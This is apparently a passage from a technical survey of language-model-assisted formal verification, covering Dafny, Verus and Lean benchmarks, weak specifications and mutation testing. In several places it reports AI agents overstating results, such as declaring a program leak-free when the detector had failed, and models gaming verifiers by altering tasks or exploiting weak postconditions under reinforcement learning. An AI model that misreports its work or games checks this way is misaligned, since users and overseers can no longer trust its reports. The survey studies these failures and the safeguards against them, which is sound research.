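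Programmers who use bounded checkers usually choose low bounds. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects in C and Rust. Just over half set a loop bound, and among these the median largest bound was two. The low bounds are less of a concern because all 24 projects use unwinding assertions and only two checks failed them. A check is often limited more by its *harness*, the short piece of code that calls the function under test and states which inputs to consider. Kolyakov and colleagues found errors in 35 harnesses. In one, a condition written with "or" instead of "and" excluded every input, so the check passed without examining any runs.

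### Counterexamples that no caller can trigger

Checking one function at a time can again flag faults that the full program never reaches. Sun and colleagues give the example of a function that reads four bytes from a given address without checking that four bytes are there. The function fails the check on its own, but every caller in the program may check the length first.

BMC-Agent uses a language model to propose a precondition for each function and a bounded model checker to test the function under that precondition. When the checker finds a counterexample, the system looks for a caller that could supply those inputs, tries to reproduce the fault by running the code, and uses the model to assess whether the fault could happen in the real system. If no caller can trigger the fault, the model proposes a stricter precondition, and a solver checks that the callers the system has found satisfy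 it.

The researchers applied this to 600 functions from VibeOS, a small operating system written largely by a language model. The checker produced 3,670 counterexamples, which the system merged into 785 groups. Only 43 candidates remained, and the researchers confirmed 21 as bugs by reading the source. By contrast, Blain and Noiseux counted every satisfying value as a proven vulnerability without tracing the callers. The extra work cost an estimated 15 cents or so per function, which is affordable for much generated code. Discarding a counterexample still carries some risk because the model can misjudge what is realistic.

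### Checkers that coding agents can call

Until recently, using verification tools took expert knowledge. *FM Meets AI* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz) presents a set of *skills*, which are instruction files that a coding agent such as Claude Code can load when needed. With these skills, the agent can look up more than 60 verifiers in the FM-Tools catalogue, compare their results in the annual verification competition, and run one in an isolated container.

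In one example, a user asked the agent to verify the memory safety of a C program that builds a linked list. Without the skills, the agent ran the program with a run-time memory checker, tried an ordinary static analyser and read through the code. It then declared that the program had no memory leaks, although the leak detector had not worked on that computer. With the skills, in a session that cost 29 cents, the agent chose PredatorHP, the competition's top tool for linked lists. PredatorHP verified that the program had no invalid memory accesses, invalid releases or leaks.

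An agent can choose a good tool and still misreport the result. In another example, the user asked for a merge sort in Java and a check of its correctness. The agent with the skills wrote the program and ran SWAT, which explored 1,279 branches and found no violation. The agent then reported that "the merge sort is correct". But SWAT had checked only arrays of four elements, and the assertions tested only whether the result was in order. A sort that wiped the array, like the faulty version of `largest`, would also have passed.

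The agent without the skills attempted a more general proof, using OpenJML to check the sort for arrays of any length. It reported that the solver timed out on the merging step. It also ran seven tests to check that the sorted array still held the original elements. This session took longer and left the proof unfinished, but its report was more accurate about what the checker had established.

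## Generating code with proofs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

OpenJML's unfinished proof of the merge sort used *deductive verification*. A deductive verifier turns a program and its specification into logical formulas. If all the formulas are true, every run of the program meets the specification, whatever the size of the input. The tool generates the formulas automatically but usually needs a person or a language model to write an invariant for each loop.

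### Proving the array-maximum function

Here is the body of `largest` in Dafny, with three lines that together state the loop invariant. The symbol `==>` means "implies".

```
r := 0;
var i := 1;
while i < a.Length
  invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
  invariant 0 <= r < i
  invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= a[r]
{
  if a[i] > a[r] { r := i; }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The third line means that a[r] is the largest of the first i elements, and the other two keep the indices in range. Dafny must prove three formulas, called *proof obligations*. Here n is the length of the array.

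The invariant must hold at the start, when r = 0 and i = 1. The precondition n > 0 gives 1 ≤ i ≤ n, and r < i. The only j to consider is 0, and a[0] ≤ a[0].

Each pass must preserve the invariant. Suppose it holds and i < n, so the loop runs again. If a[i] > a[r], then a[i] is larger than every earlier element, because none of them exceeds a[r]. The loop sets r to i, so r now points to the largest of the first i + 1 elements. Otherwise, r already points to the largest. In both cases r is less than i + 1, and i + 1 is at most n because i was less than n.

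Finally, the invariant must imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point i < n is false and the invariant guarantees i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in the other two lines gives 0 ≤ r < n and a[j] ≤ a[r] for every j from 0 to n − 1, which is the postcondition.

If we delete the line `invariant 0 <= r < i`, Dafny rejects the program, although the executable code has not changed and is still correct. When Dafny checks a pass through the loop, its only information about earlier passes comes from the invariant, and without that line it can't prove that `r` is a valid index. A failed proof attempt therefore doesn't show that a program has a bug.

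### Solvers and kernels

Dafny passes each obligation to an SMT solver, normally Z3, which searches for values that would make the obligation false. In the case where a[i] > a[r], the solver looks for an index k ≤ i with a[k] > a[i]. If k < i, then a[k] ≤ a[r] < a[i], which is a contradiction. If k = i, then a[i] would have to be greater than itself. No such k exists, so the solver returns `unsat`, which proves the obligation. On harder programs the solver may time out, and the programmer then adds intermediate assertions or *lemmas*, which are small theorems that later proofs can use.

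Verus works the same way for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Rust programs use fixed-size integers, so the solver must also prove that `i + 1` cannot overflow. In `largest`, this follows from `i < n`.

In Lean, the program is a definition and the claim that it is correct is a separate theorem:

```
theorem largest_spec (a : Array Int) (h : 0 < a.size) :
    largest a < a.size ∧
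    ∀ j, j < a.size → a[j]! ≤ a[largest a]! := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. A person or model replaces it with *tactics*, commands that break the claim into simpler ones, for example by induction on the number of passes or by splitting the comparison into its two cases. The tactics produce a complete proof, and Lean's kernel checks every step, so a faulty tactic can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

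Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, describe a trade-off between trust and automation. Dafny's guarantee depends on Z3, a very large program in which researchers have found many bugs. Lean's guarantee depends on a small kernel, but someone has to supply proof steps that Z3 would often find by itself.

### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

In *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took them from earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises with English descriptions, and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy. They deleted any existing programs and proofs, and used language models to write missing specifications and translate tasks between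 languages. A model then compared each translation with its original, and the researchers inspected a random sample.

Nine models each had five attempts per task, or ten on a difficult set about arithmetic with very large numbers. After a failure, the model received the verifier's error messages. An answer counted if the verifier accepted it and a separate check found no known trick, such as a leftover `sorry`. That check matters because models sometimes change the task. *DafnyPro (2026)* gives an example in which a model asked only to add loop invariants also changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a`, so any proof would have been about a different program.

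The success rates of 82, 44 and 27 per cent count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. They cover only about 6,900 tasks because Bursuc and colleagues removed some in quality checks and separately scored one large Lean set that had weaker specifications. The table gives percentages of tasks solved.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, at least one of nine models | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
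| All tasks, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| HumanEval exercises, any model | 93.2 | 26.1 | 8.1 |
| NumPy functions, simple set, any model | 75.9 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
| NumPy functions, larger set, any model | 77.9 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| Large-number arithmetic, any model | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |

These rates are not a ranking of the languages. Lean's rate is lower than Verus's overall but higher on two of the eight sources. The larger NumPy set makes up a quarter of the Lean tasks, and its specifications use a Lean feature that was then too new to appear much in models' training data. Without that set, the gap between Verus and Lean shrinks from 17 points to about 7.

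Tasks based on the same HumanEval exercise can differ between languages, because the Lean versions come from CLEVER, a benchmark with hand-written specifications, while models produced the Dafny and Verus versions. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated.

Progress over time is easier to measure because the tasks can stay fixed. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing Dafny programs with their proof hints removed, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1.

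### The same algorithms in three languages

*AlgoVeri* was designed to compare Dafny, Verus and Lean more fairly. Specialists wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, red-black trees, shortest paths and maximum flow. Most models had 15 rounds to correct their answers, but GPT-5.3 Codex had eight. A second model then judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm, since a slow bubble sort meets the same specification as a merge sort. Each cell below gives the percentage verified, then the percentage that also passed this judgement.

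| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.6 / 30.5 | 7.8 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of ten runs | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |

Every model did best in Dafny, but whether Verus or Lean came second depended on the model. Using the same specifications for all three languages may put Lean at a disadvantage. Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their specifications are not what a Lean programmer would naturally write.

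Gemini 3 Flash also failed in different ways in each language. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the logic, which nearly tripled its success rate. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors in the last rounds, probably because it had to follow the rules of both Rust and Verus and had seen few examples. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist and often misapplied the real ones it found.

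All the models did much worse on graph algorithms than on sorting, in every language. A rotation in a search tree affects only a few nodes, so its proof is short. To prove a whole insertion into a red-black tree correct, the model has to find an invariant that covers every path from the root and that each step preserves.

### Scores in late 2026

These results already understate what models can do. In 2025, the nine models in the vericoding benchmark together solved 8.1 per cent of the 161 specifications in CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the same specifications to coding agents that could run Lean and search its libraries. An agent using GPT-5.4 wrote a program and a correct proof for 105 of the 161 (65.2 per cent), and one using Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 104. The agents had better tools and more time, so the models account for only part of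 the gain.

Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. Two further tasks were impossible for other reasons, one because it depended on the Collatz conjecture, which was unproved at the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72 of the 78 sound tasks (92.3 per cent).

The full test in *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is harder because the model must also write its own specification from an English description and match a hidden one. The best result in the original paper was 1 of 161 tasks completed. Sosso and colleagues' best agent completed 59, and most of its other specifications were reasonable readings of the English that differed from the hidden version.

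*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) presents EasyProver, a system built on Anthropic's Fable 5. An agent that gets stuck can start other agents to try different approaches or prove a lemma. Each has its own working memory and returns only its result, so failed attempts don't fill up the first agent's memory. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

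EasyProver proved either the stated theorem or its negation for all 77 AlgoVeri tasks and all 189 tasks in VERINA, another Lean benchmark. The programs were already written, so these results aren't comparable with the 7.8 per cent in the table above, where the model also had to write the program. They do show that finding the proofs is no longer the obstacle for algorithms of this size.

Since the existing benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, AEGIS. A model writes Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A tool called Aeneas translates each solution into Lean, and the system keeps it only if both versions give the same outputs on the tests. Another agent then writes theorems about the translated program. This produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate theorems. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 theorems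 (52.7 per cent) within 30 minutes each. Its success rate was 66.7 per cent on problems LeetCode rates easy and 37.6 per cent on hard ones.

The translated programs are harder to reason about because they keep machine-level details. Each addition may overflow and each array access may fail, so even a modest theorem requires a proof that neither happens. One 67-line program sorts the elements at even and odd positions separately. It took 307 lines to prove that the program finishes without error and returns an array of the right length, and that proof doesn't show that the elements are sorted correctly.

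EasyProver left 943 statements in the sample unresolved and disproved none. One unresolved theorem states only that a standard merge sort finishes without error on arrays of 1 to 50,000 elements. There is a convincing informal argument that it does, because every index stays within a small multiple of the array's length, far below the largest 64-bit integer. But the Lean version has eight loops whose invariants depend on one another, and EasyProver did not complete the proof in time. This failure gives no additional reason to suspect a bug, whereas a proof of the negation would establish that the theorem is false.

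### Larger programs

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark have solutions of under 100 lines. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In a small banking example, one specification requires every new account to have a balance of zero. Agents had 90 minutes per project, and a project counted only if they proved every specification, since the code may violate any that is left unproved.

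GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 left more than ten specifications unproved in nine of its 16 unfinished projects, often because they all depended on an invariant that the agent had not found. In the completed projects, nearly three quarters of the lines of proof were in helper lemmas, and most of these projects used the same lemma for several specifications.

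Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by changing the algorithm. Ye and colleagues found five cases by hand in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one. The slower programs were correct and met the same specifications, which did not require speed.

Existing benchmarks also cover some kinds of program more than others. AEGIS covers lists, strings, trees and linked lists, but leaves out hash tables and programs that keep data between calls. Vero has almost no concurrent (multi-threaded) programs.

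### Concurrency and floating-point numbers

Concurrent programs are harder to verify because another thread can change shared data between any two steps. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. To prove that it ends at 2, we need an invariant that relates the counter to the number of threads that have finished adding, but no variable in the program records that number. Verus lets the programmer record it in *ghost* variables, which exist only for the proof and which the compiler removes.

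In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed such proof code from four open-source projects and asked agents to restore it without changing the program or its specification. Four coding agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 75 to 85 per cent of 75 single gaps. When the researchers removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the agents repaired only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. Of the tasks that every agent had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved five of seven single gaps but only one of seven modules. The 20-minute limit per task may have hurt the agents more on whole modules. The tasks don't test whether a model can design a correct concurrent program, because the program was already there.

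Published scores are even less informative about floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that most scientific software uses. AEGIS includes a few floating-point problems and compares their outputs within a tolerance.

The function `largest` can fail on floating-point numbers because any order comparison with `NaN`, such as > or ≤, is false. If a[0] is `NaN`, a[i] > a[0] is never true, so the function returns 0, but a[j] ≤ a[0] is false for every j. The proof for integers breaks at its first step, because a[0] ≤ a[0] is false. It also breaks in the preservation step, which assumes that a[i] ≤ a[r] whenever a[i] > a[r] is false. A precondition that excludes `NaN` repairs this proof. Proofs about programs that add or multiply floating-point numbers need much more work, because the computer rounds each result and the usual laws of arithmetic no longer hold exactly.

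### Proofs that break when code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often a Lean proof still works after the program is changed in a way that does not affect its behaviour. They made 458 altered versions of programs from VERINA, proved in Lean that each was equivalent to the original, and then rechecked the old proofs unedited.

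All the proofs survived when the change only gave the result a temporary name. After structural changes such as moving code into a helper function, only 4.3 per cent of the human-written proofs still worked, and between 13.3 and 26.8 per cent of those from three specialised proving models. A typical proof begins by replacing the function's name with its body. Once code has moved into a helper, that body is just a call to the helper, and the proof's next step cannot proceed.

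These failures were often easy to fix. When Mandiga and Li tried editing a single name, it repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 from the models. However, most of the programs were very short, and a change in behaviour may require a new invariant, which takes much more work. In a large project, changing one function can also break proofs in many other files.

Changes in the tools cause similar trouble. When Ganguly and colleagues moved CLEVER to a newer version of Lean, only 143 of the 161 tasks carried over. Dafny and Verus also depend on an SMT solver, which may prove a formula and then time out on an equivalent one with different variable names. Mandiga and Li cite *Mariposa*, a 2023 tool that measures this instability. A model that can write a new proof in minutes makes these breakages easier to repair, but someone still has to run it again and pay for the attempts.

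### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He starts from the cost of verification, which for most software exceeds the cost of the bugs it would prevent. The 2009 proof of the seL4 microkernel, for example, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line of code. Kleppmann expects language models to automate this work within a few years and make it vastly cheaper.

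He also sees a new demand for proofs, because they could let people use AI-written code without reviewing it. He considers writing proofs an ideal task for a language model, because a small, reliable checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense.

The claim about cost has held up well for small programs. Agents went from solving 8 per cent of CLEVER's specifications to 65 per cent in under a year, with no specialist guiding each proof. The saving comes from having a machine write the proofs, which have not become much shorter. In Vero, GPT-5.5's median project had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof, a ratio of about 17 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for seL4. But seL4 is far larger, at 8,700 lines of program, and GPT-5.5 left more than a third of the Vero projects incomplete.

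Larger proofs still involve people. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny (2026)*, published eleven months after Kleppmann's prediction, describes a workflow in which a model drafts and repairs the proofs while a person supervises the strategy and the technical details. Kleppmann allowed a few years for full automation, so the paper doesn't refute his prediction.

His point about invented nonsense is largely right. When models cited lemmas that do not exist, Lean rejected the proofs, and the only harm was wasted attempts. The small checker he describes matches Lean better than Dafny or Verus, whose users must also trust Z3.

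The argument is weakest in claiming that nobody would need to look at the code. In AlgoVeri, 55.8 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny programs passed the verifier, but only 40.3 per cent also passed the check for the right algorithm. Some of the programs that passed only the verifier had bypassed the proof, which automatic checks can often catch, but others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A user who read only the verifier's result would not have noticed either problem.

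Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to writing specifications, which he expects to be "vastly easier and quicker" than writing proofs by hand. It is certainly quicker, but also easy to get wrong. Half of CLEVER's handwritten specifications for short programming exercises contained errors.

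## Specifications that a wrong program can satisfy

The full postcondition of `largest` requires a valid index and also requires that no element exceed the one it points to. Suppose that a programmer, or a model, writes down only that the index must be valid. Dafny then verifies this method:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= r < a.Length
{
  r := 0;
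}
```

The proof is valid, because 0 is always an index of a non-empty array. But on [3, 5] the method returns 0, the index of the smaller number. A better solver or a smaller kernel would not catch the mistake, because it is in the specification.

### Correct and complete specifications

A specification is *correct* if it accepts every program that does what the user wants, and *complete* if it rejects every program that does not. For each valid input x, let I(x) be the set of outputs the user would accept and A(x) the set the postcondition allows. The specification is correct if I(x) ⊆ A(x) for every x, and complete if A(x) ⊆ I(x) for every x. The postcondition above is correct, but it is incomplete because it allows both 0 and 1 for the array [3, 5], where the user accepts only 1.

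Either property is easy to achieve alone. The postcondition `true` allows every output, so it is correct for any task. The postcondition `false` allows no output, so it rejects every wrong program, but also every right one that finishes. Terminology varies between papers. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula "sound" if it allows only intended outputs and "complete" if it allows all of them.

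A precondition can also be too restrictive. If it required the array to have exactly one element, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy even the full postcondition. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a specification with both faults for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter. The precondition excluded valid inputs. The postcondition covered only lower-case letters, and it required the result to be a capital letter but not necessarily the matching one. OpenJML verified the function without errors, and it also accepts the specification `ensures true`.

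Experts also write specifications that are too weak. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes the example of IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers had verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. When other researchers disabled the part that discards duplicate requests, the faulty system still passed verification.

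### A model trained on Dafny's verdict

A conscientious programmer who sees a weak postcondition may write the right program anyway. A model may be less likely to do so if its training rewards only verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, tested this kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The thesis used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the score came from the Dafny verifier.

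The tasks were programming exercises from the vericoding benchmark, with 618 for training and 265 held back for evaluation. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification and a method with an empty body. An answer scored 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A filter also gave 0 to any answer that changed the precondition or postcondition or switched off verification.

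The model wrote eight answers to each training prompt, and the training compared them with one another. An answer with reward r received the score

(r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If one answer verifies and the other seven receive no reward, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful answer then scores about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training makes every token of the successful answer more likely, even if that answer only returns 0. A serious attempt at the algorithm fails verification if it has one faulty loop invariant, so training makes it less likely.

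The average reward on the held-back tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Compiling alone earns 0.1, so this average means that between 53 and 58 per cent of the answers verified. Tan then read the answers to five of these tasks, saved throughout training, and found that the model had settled on short, repetitive programs.

One of the five tasks was about packing cowbells. Its postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. Another was to compute the area of a farm left after paths are laid across it. The prompt included a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model's program called the helper and returned its result.

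The cowbell program would be worse for a user, because it is wrong for any input whose answer is not 0, while the farm program is right as long as the helper's formula is right. Writing the farm program still taught the model nothing about finding the formula. The thesis examined only five tasks, so it cannot establish how much of the 0.581 came from weak postconditions and how much from leaked solutions.

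To fix this, Tan removed the bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 graded all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on difficulty, how well the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution it revealed. Only 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment. On the filtered tasks, the average reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

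A further run used a model with 30 billion parameters and allowed up to four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages provided after each failure. The share of tasks it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, but the 9.7 is the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt, and Tan acknowledges that several things changed at once. The larger model's own starting score of 5.4 per cent is a better baseline, and the gain is still large.

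In these experiments the specification was fixed. A model that writes its own can earn the reward more easily by making the specification weak. *Re:Form* (2025) found that a model rewarded for verifiable specifications produced weak ones, and added a further reward based on logical strength. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`. This rule excludes the emptiest specifications, but it would not exclude the cowbell postcondition, which constrains the result a little.

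### Safeguards against empty proofs

A verified program can be wrong because its proof rests on an unproved assumption, someone changed the specification, or the specification was weak from the start. Good safeguards exist against unproved assumptions and changed specifications.

Dafny and Lean both let a programmer state something as true without proving it. This is useful while a proof is unfinished, and sometimes necessary for code that the checker cannot analyze, such as a library in another language. But a single false assumption can make any statement provable. Tan's filter searched the text for a few known markers. Having the tool list every assumption a proof depends on is more reliable. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` does this for a theorem and all the lemmas it relies on, so a leftover `sorry` in a distant file appears in the list. Dafny's `audit` command produces a similar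 report. Someone must then decide whether each assumption is acceptable.

A tool can detect a changed specification by comparing it with the original. Tan's filter compared the text of the preconditions and postconditions, ignoring spaces, but this is not enough if these refer to other definitions. A postcondition `IsLargest(a, r)` can stay the same while the definition of `IsLargest` changes to one that is always true. The comparison has to cover every definition that the specification uses. If the model was asked only for a proof, the comparison also has to cover the program.

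*DafnyPro* describes a stricter check that uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations a model added, then requires the rest to match the original exactly. Cruder methods of removing annotations can break programs even when nobody is cheating, and they left 70 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench unable to compile.

In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 630 C programs, each containing an assertion to prove, and asked open models to add the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that the verifier Frama-C needed. They first counted every answer that Frama-C accepted. When they also required the program's structure to match the original and every original assertion to be present, scores fell by about a fifth on average.

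| Model and programs | First attempts that verified (%) | Verified and left the task unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, programs from before 2025 | 44.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, programs from 2025 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programs from before 2025 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programs from 2025 | 3.6 | 0.25 |

Some rejected answers were not attempts to cheat. One model turned a global variable into a macro, which did not affect the result. Another had to prove that every element of an array is 0, and changed the assertion to allow elements beyond roughly the 16-millionth to be 1. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions were equivalent. A text comparison must still reject both answers because it cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) add in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*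 that a ban on all changes would leave some programs unverified, because they verify only after someone strengthens the specification or edits the code.

These safeguards don't detect a specification that was weak from the start. A list of assumptions shows whether the proof is finished, and a comparison shows whether it proves the original statement. The cowbell program passes both checks, since it has no unproved assumptions and its postcondition is the one in the prompt. Because both checks take the original statement as the standard, finding a fault in that statement requires other evidence of what the program should do.

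### Mutation testing

If a program does more than its specification requires, the specification may have left something out. *Mutation testing* looks for such gaps by making a small change to the program, such as replacing one comparison with another, and running the verifier again with the same specification. The changed program, or *mutant*, is "killed" if it fails to verify and "alive" if it still verifies.

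The table shows four mutants of `largest`. The loop has only the invariants that each postcondition needs.

| Change to the program | Postcondition 0 ≤ r < n only | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > a[r]` becomes `a[i] < a[r]` | alive | killed |
| `a[i] > a[r]` becomes `a[i] >= a[r]` | alive | alive |
| `while i < n` becomes `while i != n` | alive | alive |
| delete `i = i + 1` | killed | killed |

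The mutant with `<` finds the smallest element, so its survival exposes the weak postcondition. The mutant with `>=`, which picked the wrong winner in the auction, survives even the full postcondition. That is a fault only if how ties are broken matters to the caller. The mutant with `!=` behaves exactly like the original, because i rises by one at a time and cannot skip n. Such an *equivalent* mutant survives any specification that the original meets, and someone has to recognise it as a false alarm.

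Killed mutants can also be misleading, because a specification with a weak postcondition can still kill many of them through its loop invariants. If the loop starts at i = 0 instead of 1, the program does one needless comparison and returns the same result, but Dafny rejects it because the invariant 1 ≤ i is false at the start.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (*MutDafny*, 2025) built a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs, some taken from mutation tools for other languages and some from 1,475 corrections in public Dafny projects. In one example, a method returns the elements common to two arrays. Its postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but did not require every common element to be in the result. They deleted the lines that add elements to the result, and the method still verified even though it now always returned an empty list. Changing "implies"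 to "if and only if" in the postcondition makes verification of the empty-list version fail, although the proof of the original method then needs another loop invariant.

They ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code they examined.

Silva and colleagues remove much of the manual work by running the surviving mutants. If a mutant verifies but gives a different output from the original on some valid input, the specification allows at least two answers for that input. The mutant and the input together form a *certificate of weakness*, which anyone can check with Dafny. One certificate is for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. The postcondition required only a result of at least 0, as in the cowbell task, so a mutant that always returns 0 verified. With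 one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the answer is 462.

The tool, DafnyCert, can also prove that a specification allows only one result for each input. It generates a method that calls the original twice with equal inputs and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's specification, not its body, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification determines the result.

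Silva and colleagues produced certificates for 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 91.3 per cent of them automatically. They certified 3,323 of the specifications (85 per cent) as weak. Human annotators had labelled the specifications of the 218 methods from one benchmark, and 19 of those they considered strong turned out to be weak.

A specification that is "weak" in this technical sense may still be what the user wants. The full postcondition of `largest` is weak because it allows both index 1 and index 2 for the array [3, 5, 5]. The 85 per cent therefore includes some specifications that leave a choice open on purpose.

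### Specifications written by models

Models can now write the specification as well as the program and the proof. Wrong loop invariants, the most common error in LiveFMBench, are harmless because they can only make the verifier reject the program. A weak postcondition is more dangerous because the verifier can accept a wrong program that satisfies it.

Fan and colleagues studied 303 C functions with VeriFast, a verifier for programs that use pointers. VeriFast specifications must describe both what a function computes and which parts of memory it may use. They described each function in three ways: in English, with a formal precondition and postcondition, and with a fuller formal version that included details such as limits on integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each had to add everything VeriFast needed to every description, which gave 2,727 results.

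VeriFast verified 31.4 per cent of the results overall, including 24.6 per cent of those that started from English descriptions and 39.9 per cent of those that started from the fullest formal ones. The researchers also judged by hand whether each result kept the intended precondition and postcondition. The meaning was the same in 87 per cent of cases, stronger in 5 per cent and weaker in 4 per cent, and the rest had changed in other ways. When the models had to translate from English, 114 of 909 specifications (about one in eight) were too weak, compared with 2 of the 1,818 that started from a formal version.

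In 9.0 per cent of the results, the model also changed what the C code does or made it fail to compile. More than half of these were compiler errors, which are obvious failures.

A model that writes a specification from existing code may also copy the code's bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with incorrect programs and English requirements. Sometimes the incorrect program verified against the generated specification, which should have exposed the bug. In most of these cases (about 82 per cent for GPT-5.5), the specification described the faulty behaviour as if it were the requirement, rather than just being too weak to rule it out. A proof that such a program meets its specification shows only that the model described the code accurately.

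Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications on pairs of inputs and expected outputs, without relying on a program that meets the specifications. Six models wrote Rocq specifications for all 164 HumanEval exercises from the English description and a reference program. One exercise is to sort only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, so [9, 1, 1, 4] should become [4, 1, 1, 9]. The method inserts this input and output into the generated specification and asks a model to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts them.

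A specification also has to reject wrong outputs. One that requires the chosen positions to be in order and the others to stay the same, but does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, accepts the wrong output [0, 1, 1, 0]. Proving that it accepts this output shows that it is too weak. The ten wrong outputs for each exercise came from running mutants of the reference program, and the correct outputs came from an existing set with an average of 756 tests per exercise.

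Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 28.05 per cent of its specifications passing every test. GPT-5 scored 15.24 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus 14.63 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 1.22 per cent. These figures are a limited measure of the specifications' quality, because proofs often failed even for specifications written by the researchers. They had spent several person-weeks writing these for the same exercises and had reviewed one another's work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, could prove that the specifications accepted all the correct outputs for only 30.49 per cent of them.

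The top score is therefore close to the best that the method could measure, and many of the failures may have been failures to find a proof rather than faults in the specifications. Yang and colleagues note that a finished proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may be the fault of the specification or of the prover. The clearest weakness they found was in syntax, since 22 per cent of Gemini's specifications and 92 per cent of DeepSeek's did not compile. Testing with wrong outputs eliminated no specification that had accepted all the correct ones. The specifications may have been precise, but ten wrong outputs per exercise is also a fairly easy test. When the model judged that a specification rejected an output, it did not have to prove this.

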